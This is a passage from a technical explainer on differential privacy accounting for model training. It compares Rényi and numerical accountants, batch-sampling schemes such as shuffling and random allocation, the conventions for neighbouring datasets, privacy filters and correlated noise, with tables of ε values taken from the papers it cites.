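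The safe procedure, which Zhu and colleagues also describe, is to compose the addition and removal cases separately and take the larger δ at every ε. Lebeda and colleagues prove that, for both Gaussian and Laplace noise, the same datasets remain the worst within each case after any number of steps. Zhu and colleagues say earlier work analyzed only the removal pair, which proves a guarantee only against removal. Mironov and colleagues prove that removal gives the larger Rényi divergence at every order, but this doesn't establish that it also gives the larger δ at every ε.

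### Batches of a fixed size

Lebeda and colleagues also warn against computing ε for independent sampling when the program draws fixed-size batches. In a fixed-size batch, one person's example takes the place of another, so the sum can change by 2C even under the add/remove convention, as it can when a record is replaced. The same guarantee then requires twice as much noise.

If the 10,000-step run drew exactly 1% of the examples at each step with the same noise, its ε would rise from 0.947 to about 2.2. The gap is wider when there is less noise, because e^(1/σ²) grows very quickly as σ falls. By the central limit formula, doubling the shift multiplies μ by 2.1 at σ = 4 and by 5.6 at σ = 1. Lebeda and colleagues found realistic DP-SGD settings where ε is about 1 with independent sampling and above 10 with fixed-size batches. Most training code instead shuffles the dataset and divides it into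 batches, which needs its own analysis.

Under the replace convention, an accountant may also have to consider several pairs of datasets at once, as Lebeda and colleagues show. They built a numerical accountant for fixed-size batches under this convention and found that it did not generally give a smaller ε than a Rényi accountant.

### When a Rényi accountant gives the smaller total

Bok found in October 2026 that, in this setting, a Rényi accountant can do better than numerical accountants. A numerical accountant's total is exact only for the pair of distributions it starts from, and different accountants may need different pairs. Researchers often call numerical accountants "lossless" because they convert to (ε, δ) without losing information.

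With fixed-size batches of b examples from a dataset of n, a given record is in each batch with probability p = b/n. Replacing the record changes the output only for batches that contain it. Let a be the change in the sum when the original record takes the place of another example in the batch, and a′ the change when the replacement record takes that same place. Clipping limits the lengths of a, a′ and a − a′ to 2C.

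A lossless accountant needs one pair of distributions that is bad enough at every γ. The pair must be at least as bad as the case in which a has its full length and a′ is zero when γ ≥ 1, and at least as bad as the reverse case when γ < 1. Neither case covers both ranges, so the accountant combines them into an artificial pair that is easier to tell apart than the pair in either case.

A Rényi accountant works at one order at a time, so it needs to satisfy only one inequality and can use a single choice of a and a′. Bok proves that in the worst case the points 0, a and a′ form an isosceles triangle, which leaves only one number to search over. At high orders the triangle is degenerate, with a′ equal to zero. When p is small enough, the triangle is equilateral.

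Bok compared the two kinds of accountant for 250 to 64,000 steps, with p between 0.0025 and 0.04 and noise multipliers between 0.5 and 4. (In Bok's notation, σ runs from 1 to 8.) At p = 0.01, a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the results were:

| Steps | Bok's Rényi accountant | Lossless accountant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.77 | 1.34 | +31% |
| 1,000 | 2.44 | 2.51 | −3% |
| 4,000 | 4.75 | 5.28 | −10% |
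| 32,000 | 15.83 | 18.16 | −13% |

The Rényi accountant's advantage grows with the number of steps because the slack in the artificial pair affects every step, while Rényi accounting loses precision mainly in the single conversion at the end. Bok calculates the limit as T grows and p shrinks with p²T fixed. In this limit, the lossless total approaches that of a Gaussian run with some μ, and the Rényi curve approaches that of a Gaussian run with a smaller μ. At a noise multiplier of 1, Bok's formulas make the second μ about 14% smaller. The conversion to (ε, δ) offsets part of this gain. At a noise multiplier of 4, the second μ is only 8% smaller, and the Rényi total at p = 0.01 is just 2% smaller even after 64,000 steps.

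The Rényi accountant gives a looser bound in short runs, sometimes much looser. For 250 steps with p = 0.0025 and a noise multiplier of 1, it gives ε = 1.03, while the lossless total is 0.33. It also gives the larger total in every case that Bok lists at δ = 10⁻⁶ with a noise multiplier of 0.5. After 4,000 such steps with p = 0.0025, it gives 13.03, while the lossless total is 9.76.

The advantage also depends on Bok's sharper bound. In the 4,000-step row of the table, two earlier Rényi accountants for the same setting give 8.14 and 8.42, well above the lossless total. Bok uses the tighter closed-form conversion to (ε, δ), so Riess and colleagues' optimal conversion might reduce the Rényi totals further.

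Both totals are valid for the same run, so an engineer can compute both and report the smaller one. Computing both helps only where the two methods use different dominating pairs. With independent sampling under the add/remove convention, both methods start from the same pairs, so the Rényi total is never smaller. Bok does not settle whether a numerical accountant could avoid the artificial pair by using a weaker condition than domination at every γ.

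### Summarising the curve

A numerical accountant produces the whole privacy profile, but a publication usually has room for only one or two numbers. Gomez and colleagues measured how much information such summaries lose. Their measure, regret, is the smallest distance the exact trade-off curve must move down and to the left so that no part of it lies above the curve implied by the summary. A summary misstates the attacker's advantage by at most twice its regret.

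They tested an image classifier trained for 2,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 9.4 and a sampling rate of about 0.33:

| Summary | Regret |
|---|---|
| One μ | 0.1% |
| Whole Rényi curve | 20.8% |
| One (ε, δ) pair, δ = 10⁻⁵ | 21.7% |
| One ρ | 21.8% |

The single parameter μ describes the run far better than the whole Rényi curve because the total privacy loss of a long run is close to normal, so a Gaussian curve fits it well. Bounds derived from the other summaries must also hold for mechanisms with very different losses.

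Gomez and colleagues find this μ by computing the trade-off curve with a numerical accountant, then taking the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never exceeds it. The result is 1.57, slightly above the 1.56 given by the central limit formula. Once the trade-off curve is available, finding μ takes microseconds.

The fit improves with more steps and more noise, but it doesn't depend in a simple way on the sampling rate. As a rule of thumb, Gomez and colleagues find that the regret stays below 0.01 when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and there are at least 400 steps. In that case, μ overstates the attacker's advantage by at most 2 percentage points. If the fit is poor, they recommend publishing a table of the curve or the tightest guarantee available, along with the usual ε at a fixed δ. A single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero doesn't imply any finite μ, because it allows a mechanism that occasionally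 publishes a raw record.

The value of 1.57 doesn't cover the most extreme outputs. Sampling leaves the smallest valid ρ unchanged, and μ-GDP implies (μ²/2)-zCDP, so a μ that held for every output would have to be at least √T/σ ≈ 4.8. Events that require a μ near 4.8 are far too rare for a numerical accountant to detect. The 1.57 figure is still useful for describing the run, but publishing ε at a stated δ alongside it gives readers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the extreme tail.

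### Software

Widely used libraries already include numerical accountants. According to Bok, Opacus, a PyTorch library for private training, and JAX-Privacy both offer Rényi and lossless accountants. Ullah and colleagues list Opacus and Google's dp-accounting among the software that tracks the whole trade-off curve internally. Several research groups have also released programs, including prv_accountant by Gopi and colleagues, autodp by Zhu and colleagues, and gdpnum, which Gomez and colleagues wrote to compute μ and its regret.

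Since one library can contain several accountants, its name alone does not identify the method behind a published ε.

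## What every total assumes about the training run

An accountant computes ε from an engineer's description of the training run. If the real run forms its batches differently, the ε can be too small even when the calculation is correct. If outsiders see less of the training than the analysis assumes, the ε may be larger than necessary.

### Shuffled batches

The totals for minibatch training usually assume independent (Poisson) sampling, but most training code shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size. Poisson sampling is less practical because reading a very large dataset in random order is slow and batches of varying size are awkward for the software. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* described shuffling in practice but analyzed independent sampling. According to *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), state-of-the-art implementations often still shuffle while reporting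 guarantees for Poisson sampling.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed how much this can matter. They considered one pass over the data in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶:

| Batches | ε |
|---|---|
| Poisson sampling | below 1.96 |
| Shuffled | above 10.994 |
| Fixed order, no shuffling | 10.997 |

Without shuffling, each example takes part in one known step, so the last figure is the exact ε of a single Gaussian release with σ = 0.5. Shuffling lowers this ε by at most 0.003. A team that shuffled its data but used a Poisson accountant would have reported less than a fifth of the true ε.

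Shuffling helps so little because the other examples' gradients can reveal which batch contains the person. Suppose each gradient is a single number, +1 for the person and −1 for everyone else. In the neighbouring dataset, a null record with a gradient of zero replaces the person. This "zero-out" convention keeps the dataset the same size and gives the same sensitivity as adding or removing a record. The gradients in a batch of b examples sum to −b if the batch contains neither the person nor the null record, −b + 2 if it contains the person, and −b + 1 if it contains the null record.

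After adding b to every noisy sum, an attacker sees 9,999 values centred at 0 and one centred at either 2 or 1. A value above 4.25 is strong evidence for 2. If the true centre is 1, that batch exceeds 4.25 about 400 times as often as all the other batches combined, so knowing which batch it is would help the attacker very little. Under Poisson sampling, the attacker can't learn anything from the other examples about which batches include the person's example. Once the attacker subtracts everyone else's contributions, all 10,000 values are centred at 0 if the person is absent, and any of them could be misleadingly extreme.

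The gap remains at higher noise. At σ = 1.3, Chua and colleagues find that ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling but above 0.26 for shuffling. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) also reports substantial gaps over several epochs, and presents a system that makes true Poisson sampling practical for large datasets.

Tight accounting for shuffling is still an open problem, but we can compute a safe total because shuffling never weakens the guarantee that holds for a fixed order. Under the zero-out convention, a run with E passes over the data is at least as private as E Gaussian steps without sampling, for which μ = √E/σ.

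### Giving each example a fixed number of turns

*Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) avoids the leak with a small change to shuffling. It puts each example into one batch, chosen uniformly and independently of the other examples. Batch sizes then vary, so the other examples no longer reveal where the person's example is. An engineer can cap the batch size with a small loss of privacy and fill short batches with zero-weight examples.

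They proved that this scheme is never less private than shuffling. On two advertising datasets, with 46 million and 16 million examples, it gave models of similar quality to shuffling at the same noise level. In practical settings, its ε was similar to or lower than that of Poisson sampling.

Random allocation generalises the idea by using each example in exactly k of the T steps, with every choice of k steps equally likely. Dong and Özgür (2026) argue in *Less Random, More Private* that, among schemes that treat examples independently and use each one k times on average, this is the best when there is either very little noise or very much. When there is little noise, the privacy loss depends mainly on how often the person's example was used. With Poisson sampling over 176 steps and an average of three appearances, about one example in a thousand appears at least ten times. Such examples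 raise δ, and fixing the count at three prevents them.

When there is a lot of noise, the average participation in each step matters most. Poisson sampling and random allocation have the same average, so their totals converge. Dong and Özgür calculated the noise multiplier that each scheme needs in more than 60 configurations, most of them from published experiments. In these four, δ is about 10⁻⁵:

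| Target ε | T | k | Poisson | Random allocation, simulation | Random allocation, Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 176 | 3 | 0.560 | 0.506 | 0.588 |
| 3 | 176 | 3 | 0.787 | 0.738 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 2,344 | 30 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 906 | 297 | 36.9 | 37.0 | 48.4 |

The first row shows the largest saving, 9.6% less noise. The last two columns both describe random allocation, but the Rényi analysis in the last column is loose enough to make it look worse than Poisson sampling.

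The tighter figures come from a Monte Carlo accountant, which simulates many outputs and averages max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)) over their losses Z. The loss of one output depends on an average over every possible choice of k steps. Computing this average recursively, one step at a time, takes about T × k operations, and a quick upper bound lets the program skip most outputs. Because simulation can err, part of δ in the certified figures covers that risk. Finding each noise level took between 12 minutes and 12 hours on 16 to 32 processor cores.

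Feldman and Shenfeld (2026), in *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*, compute the whole privacy loss distribution without simulation. For k = 1, the total loss is the logarithm of the *average* of the steps' likelihood ratios, so the accountant has to add ratios instead of their logarithms. The ratios can span many orders of magnitude, which makes an evenly spaced grid impractical. They therefore space the grid evenly only between consecutive powers of two and use a separate Fourier transform for each interval. In one demanding case, the calculation took 0.012 seconds and lowered the bound on ε from 0.985 to 0.92. They report that, for Gaussian noise, random allocation is slightly more private than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings.

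Closed formulas are also available for rough planning. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) studies one epoch of M steps with k = 1. It cites an earlier proof that a noise multiplier below 1/√(2 ln M) can't give meaningful privacy, while its own bounds require at least √(3/ln M). For 10,000 steps, these thresholds are 0.23 and 0.57.

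In the worked example, with σ = 1 and about 1.14 million steps, the formula guarantees that an attacker's detection rate exceeds the false-positive rate by at most 1 percentage point. This bound is conservative, since a numerical approximation gives a gap of about 0.05 points.

### When a Poisson total carries over

Since the two schemes are so close, an engineer might run random allocation and report the Poisson total. Che and Xu (2026) show in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* that, for removing a record, the Poisson value is an upper bound on random allocation's Rényi divergence at every whole-number order from 2 upwards. But at orders below 1.5, random allocation with k = 1 has the larger divergence once there are enough steps.

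A numerical accountant for random allocation can't use the distributions for Poisson sampling. In one epoch of 10,000 steps, Poisson sampling has a 37% chance of never selecting a given example. Any output is therefore at least 0.37 times as likely with the example in the dataset as without it, so *adding* an example needs no δ once ε is slightly above 1. Random allocation always uses the example, so this lower bound no longer holds and some δ is necessary. The difference may not affect the ε of a single epoch, where removing an example is often the worse case, but composing several epochs requires distributions that are valid at every threshold.

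### Replacing a record

The definition of neighbouring datasets can change ε more than choosing a good accountant does. In the 100-step run without sampling, switching from the add/remove convention to the replace convention doubles μ from 1 to 2 and raises ε from 4.38 to 10.0. ε more than doubles because the mean total loss grows with the square of μ, from 0.5 to 2. To certify an ε of 4.38 under the replace convention, an engineer would have to raise the noise multiplier from 10 to 20.

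A reader who has only the published pair (4.38, 10⁻⁵) can derive a replace guarantee by treating a replacement as one removal followed by one addition. The general rule gives an ε of 8.76, but δ rises to (1 + e^4.38) × 10⁻⁵, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴. At the same ε, the exact profile for μ = 2 gives a δ of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

### Releasing only the final model

Composition theorems assume that an observer sees every noisy sum, but many teams publish only the finished model. Post-processing guarantees that the finished model is at least as private as the full sequence of sums. Whether it is more private depends on how training carries information from one step to the next.

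In a simple model, training has one parameter w. Everyone else's gradients pull w towards zero, so that each step multiplies it by a factor c and then subtracts the learning rate times the person's gradient of 1 plus fresh noise. If c is below 1, later steps shrink the person's early contributions. They also shrink the early noise, but the contributions all point the same way while the noise partly cancels. Adding up both series gives the final parameter's μ:

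μ = (1/σ) · √[(1 − c^T)/(1 + c^T) · (1 + c)/(1 − c)].

With σ = 10 and c = 0.9, this compares with the full sequence as follows:

| Steps | μ, every step visible | μ, final model only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.44 |

At δ = 10⁻⁵, the final model's ε levels off at about 1.7, while the ε for all 10,000 steps is about 92. The final model's ε levels off because each contribution to the model shrinks as training continues, by a factor of nearly 40,000 after 100 steps.

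If c equals 1, hiding the intermediate steps gives no extra privacy. The final parameter then depends on the sum of all the noisy gradients, which is as informative as the full list, so μ is √T/σ again. A convex loss therefore helps only if it also curves strongly enough for each step to pull different parameter values together, or if the parameters must stay inside a bounded region. Two runs in a bounded region can never be further apart than its width, so the noise from enough final steps can hide their earlier differences.

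Bok notes that published privacy bounds for the last model alone sometimes stop growing with the number of steps, but rely on restrictive assumptions, such as convex losses, that neural networks don't meet. In the balls-and-bins paper, Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Annamalai that, for general non-convex losses, the privacy analysis of the last model under Poisson sampling is no better than that of the full sequence of models. A better guarantee therefore can't hold for every loss function, though a particular network may still leak less than its total implies.

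### What audits can establish

An audit tests the total from the other side. The auditor trains many models with and without a chosen record, tries to tell which are which, and records the detection and false-positive rates. Rearranging the definition of differential privacy gives

ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

An audit gives a lower bound on ε, so it can show that a claimed ε is too small but can't prove that it is large enough. The auditor also has to account for chance in the measured rates.

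In the simple training model with 100 steps, the best attack on the full sequence detects 1.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which proves that ε is at least 2.9; the true value is 4.38. The best attack on the final parameter alone detects 0.4% at the same false-positive rate, which proves that ε is at least 1.4; the true value is 1.7. Both bounds fall short because the outputs that determine ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ are much rarer than one in a thousand. A low audit result may therefore mean that the hidden steps add protection, that the attack is weak, or that the auditor ran too few trials.

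Audits are most conclusive when they contradict a claim. Che and Xu report that, for fixed-size batches and shuffling, audits found a gap of up to a factor of four between the real and reported guarantees. A successful attack is enough to refute a total that assumes Poisson sampling, even without a tight analysis of shuffling.

### Noise levels chosen during training

If an engineer lowers the noise because the model has stopped improving, ordinary composition no longer applies, and the run needs a privacy filter. The filter tracks the run's accumulated privacy loss and blocks any step that would exceed a fixed privacy budget.

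For Gaussian noise without sampling, using the filter does not increase the total. *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that the run satisfies μ-GDP as long as the squares of the steps' μ values add up to at most μ², however the engineer chooses them. Suppose the budget is μ = 1 and the first 64 steps use σ = 10. Their squares add up to 0.64, which leaves 0.36. The engineer can then look at the model and choose 9 more steps at σ = 5, or 144 more at σ = 20. Either way, the total is ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

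*Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) extends this kind of analysis to separate accounts for each person.

It seems natural to build the same filter from the full privacy loss distribution, which is usually more accurate. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, prove that this can fail. A small example shows how. The first step reports a hidden bit by randomised response with ε0 = 1. The second step is either the same mechanism again or one that publishes the bit outright with probability 10% and otherwise reveals nothing. At ε = 0.5, the possible plans need these values of δ:

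| Second step | Smallest valid δ |
|---|---|
| Always randomised response | 0.415 |
| Always the 10% mechanism | 0.359 |
| Chosen after seeing the first output | 0.442 |

A filter with a budget of (0.5, 0.42) would allow either second step, since each fixed plan fits. But an adversary can use randomised response when the first output points to one dataset and the 10% mechanism when it points to the other. Each mechanism is then used where it is more damaging, so the mixed plan exceeds the budget even though both fixed plans stay within it.

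This can't happen with Gaussian steps, because the step with the larger μ is worse in every case. Regehr and colleagues show that, apart from degenerate mechanisms, a filter based on exact accounting is safe for every budget only when all the permitted mechanisms and their combinations can be ranked this way. Sampled Gaussian steps can't be, and *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) shows that such a filter can fail for adaptive sequences of them. It describes Rényi accounting, which does have valid and tight filters, as the current state of the art.

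Regehr and colleagues prove that this failure is limited for mechanisms that are equally private in both directions. Given an (ε, δ) budget, the actual privacy parameters are at most χ(ε + 1) and χδ, where χ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

They also give a filter that is safe and often allows more steps than adding squares of μ. After each step, it sets the new budget to the largest μ′ for which a Gaussian release with that μ′, combined with the step's *full* loss distribution, still fits within the current budget. For many small steps of pure differential privacy, each step uses about ε0² of the squared budget instead of (π/2)ε0², so the filter allows about 57% more of them on average.

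### Correlated noise

Some training methods deliberately subtract part of the noise from earlier steps in later steps, so that less of it accumulates in the model. Step-by-step composition then gives the wrong total, because an observer who has seen the earlier outputs already knows something about the later noise.

When noise is correlated across steps, accounting for each step alone can understate the privacy loss, as an example with two steps shows. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. The first step adds z₁ to its sum, and the second adds z₂ − 0.5z₁. The batches don't overlap, so each example's gradient shifts only one step's sum, by 1. For an example in the first batch, looking at that step alone gives μ² = 1/σ². But an attacker can add half of the first output to the second, which cancels z₁ and leaves a second measurement with independent noise z₂, in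 which the example's shift is 0.5. The correct value is μ² = 1.25/σ². An example in the second batch has μ² = 1/σ², so the first batch is the worse case.

The remedy is to treat all the outputs as one long vector with a single draw of multivariate normal noise. If x lists the person's shift at each step and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, then

μ² = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x.

The inverse matrix recombines the outputs to make their noise independent, as the attacker did by hand. For independent noise and a shift of 1 at every step, the formula reduces to T/σ². If there is no random sampling, the exact Gaussian profile then gives ε without a composition theorem.

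The formula also shows how correlating the noise can reduce the noise in the total. In the two-step example, μ = 1 requires σ² = 1.25. The noise in the total of the two outputs is 0.5z₁ + z₂, which has a variance of 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56, compared with 2 for independent noise with the same guarantee. This advantage depends on each example taking part only once. If one example could shift both sums, μ² would be 3.25/σ², and the correlated scheme would leave slightly more noise in the total than the independent one.

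Random batches turn the single normal distribution into a mixture, with one component for each set of steps the person might take part in. Che and Xu analyse this mixture for gradients that don't depend on earlier outputs. They show that the whole-number Rényi bounds for Poisson sampling still cover random allocation if the correlations meet a condition that a computer can check quickly. It is still an open question whether their result extends to gradients that respond to earlier noisy outputs, as they do in real training.
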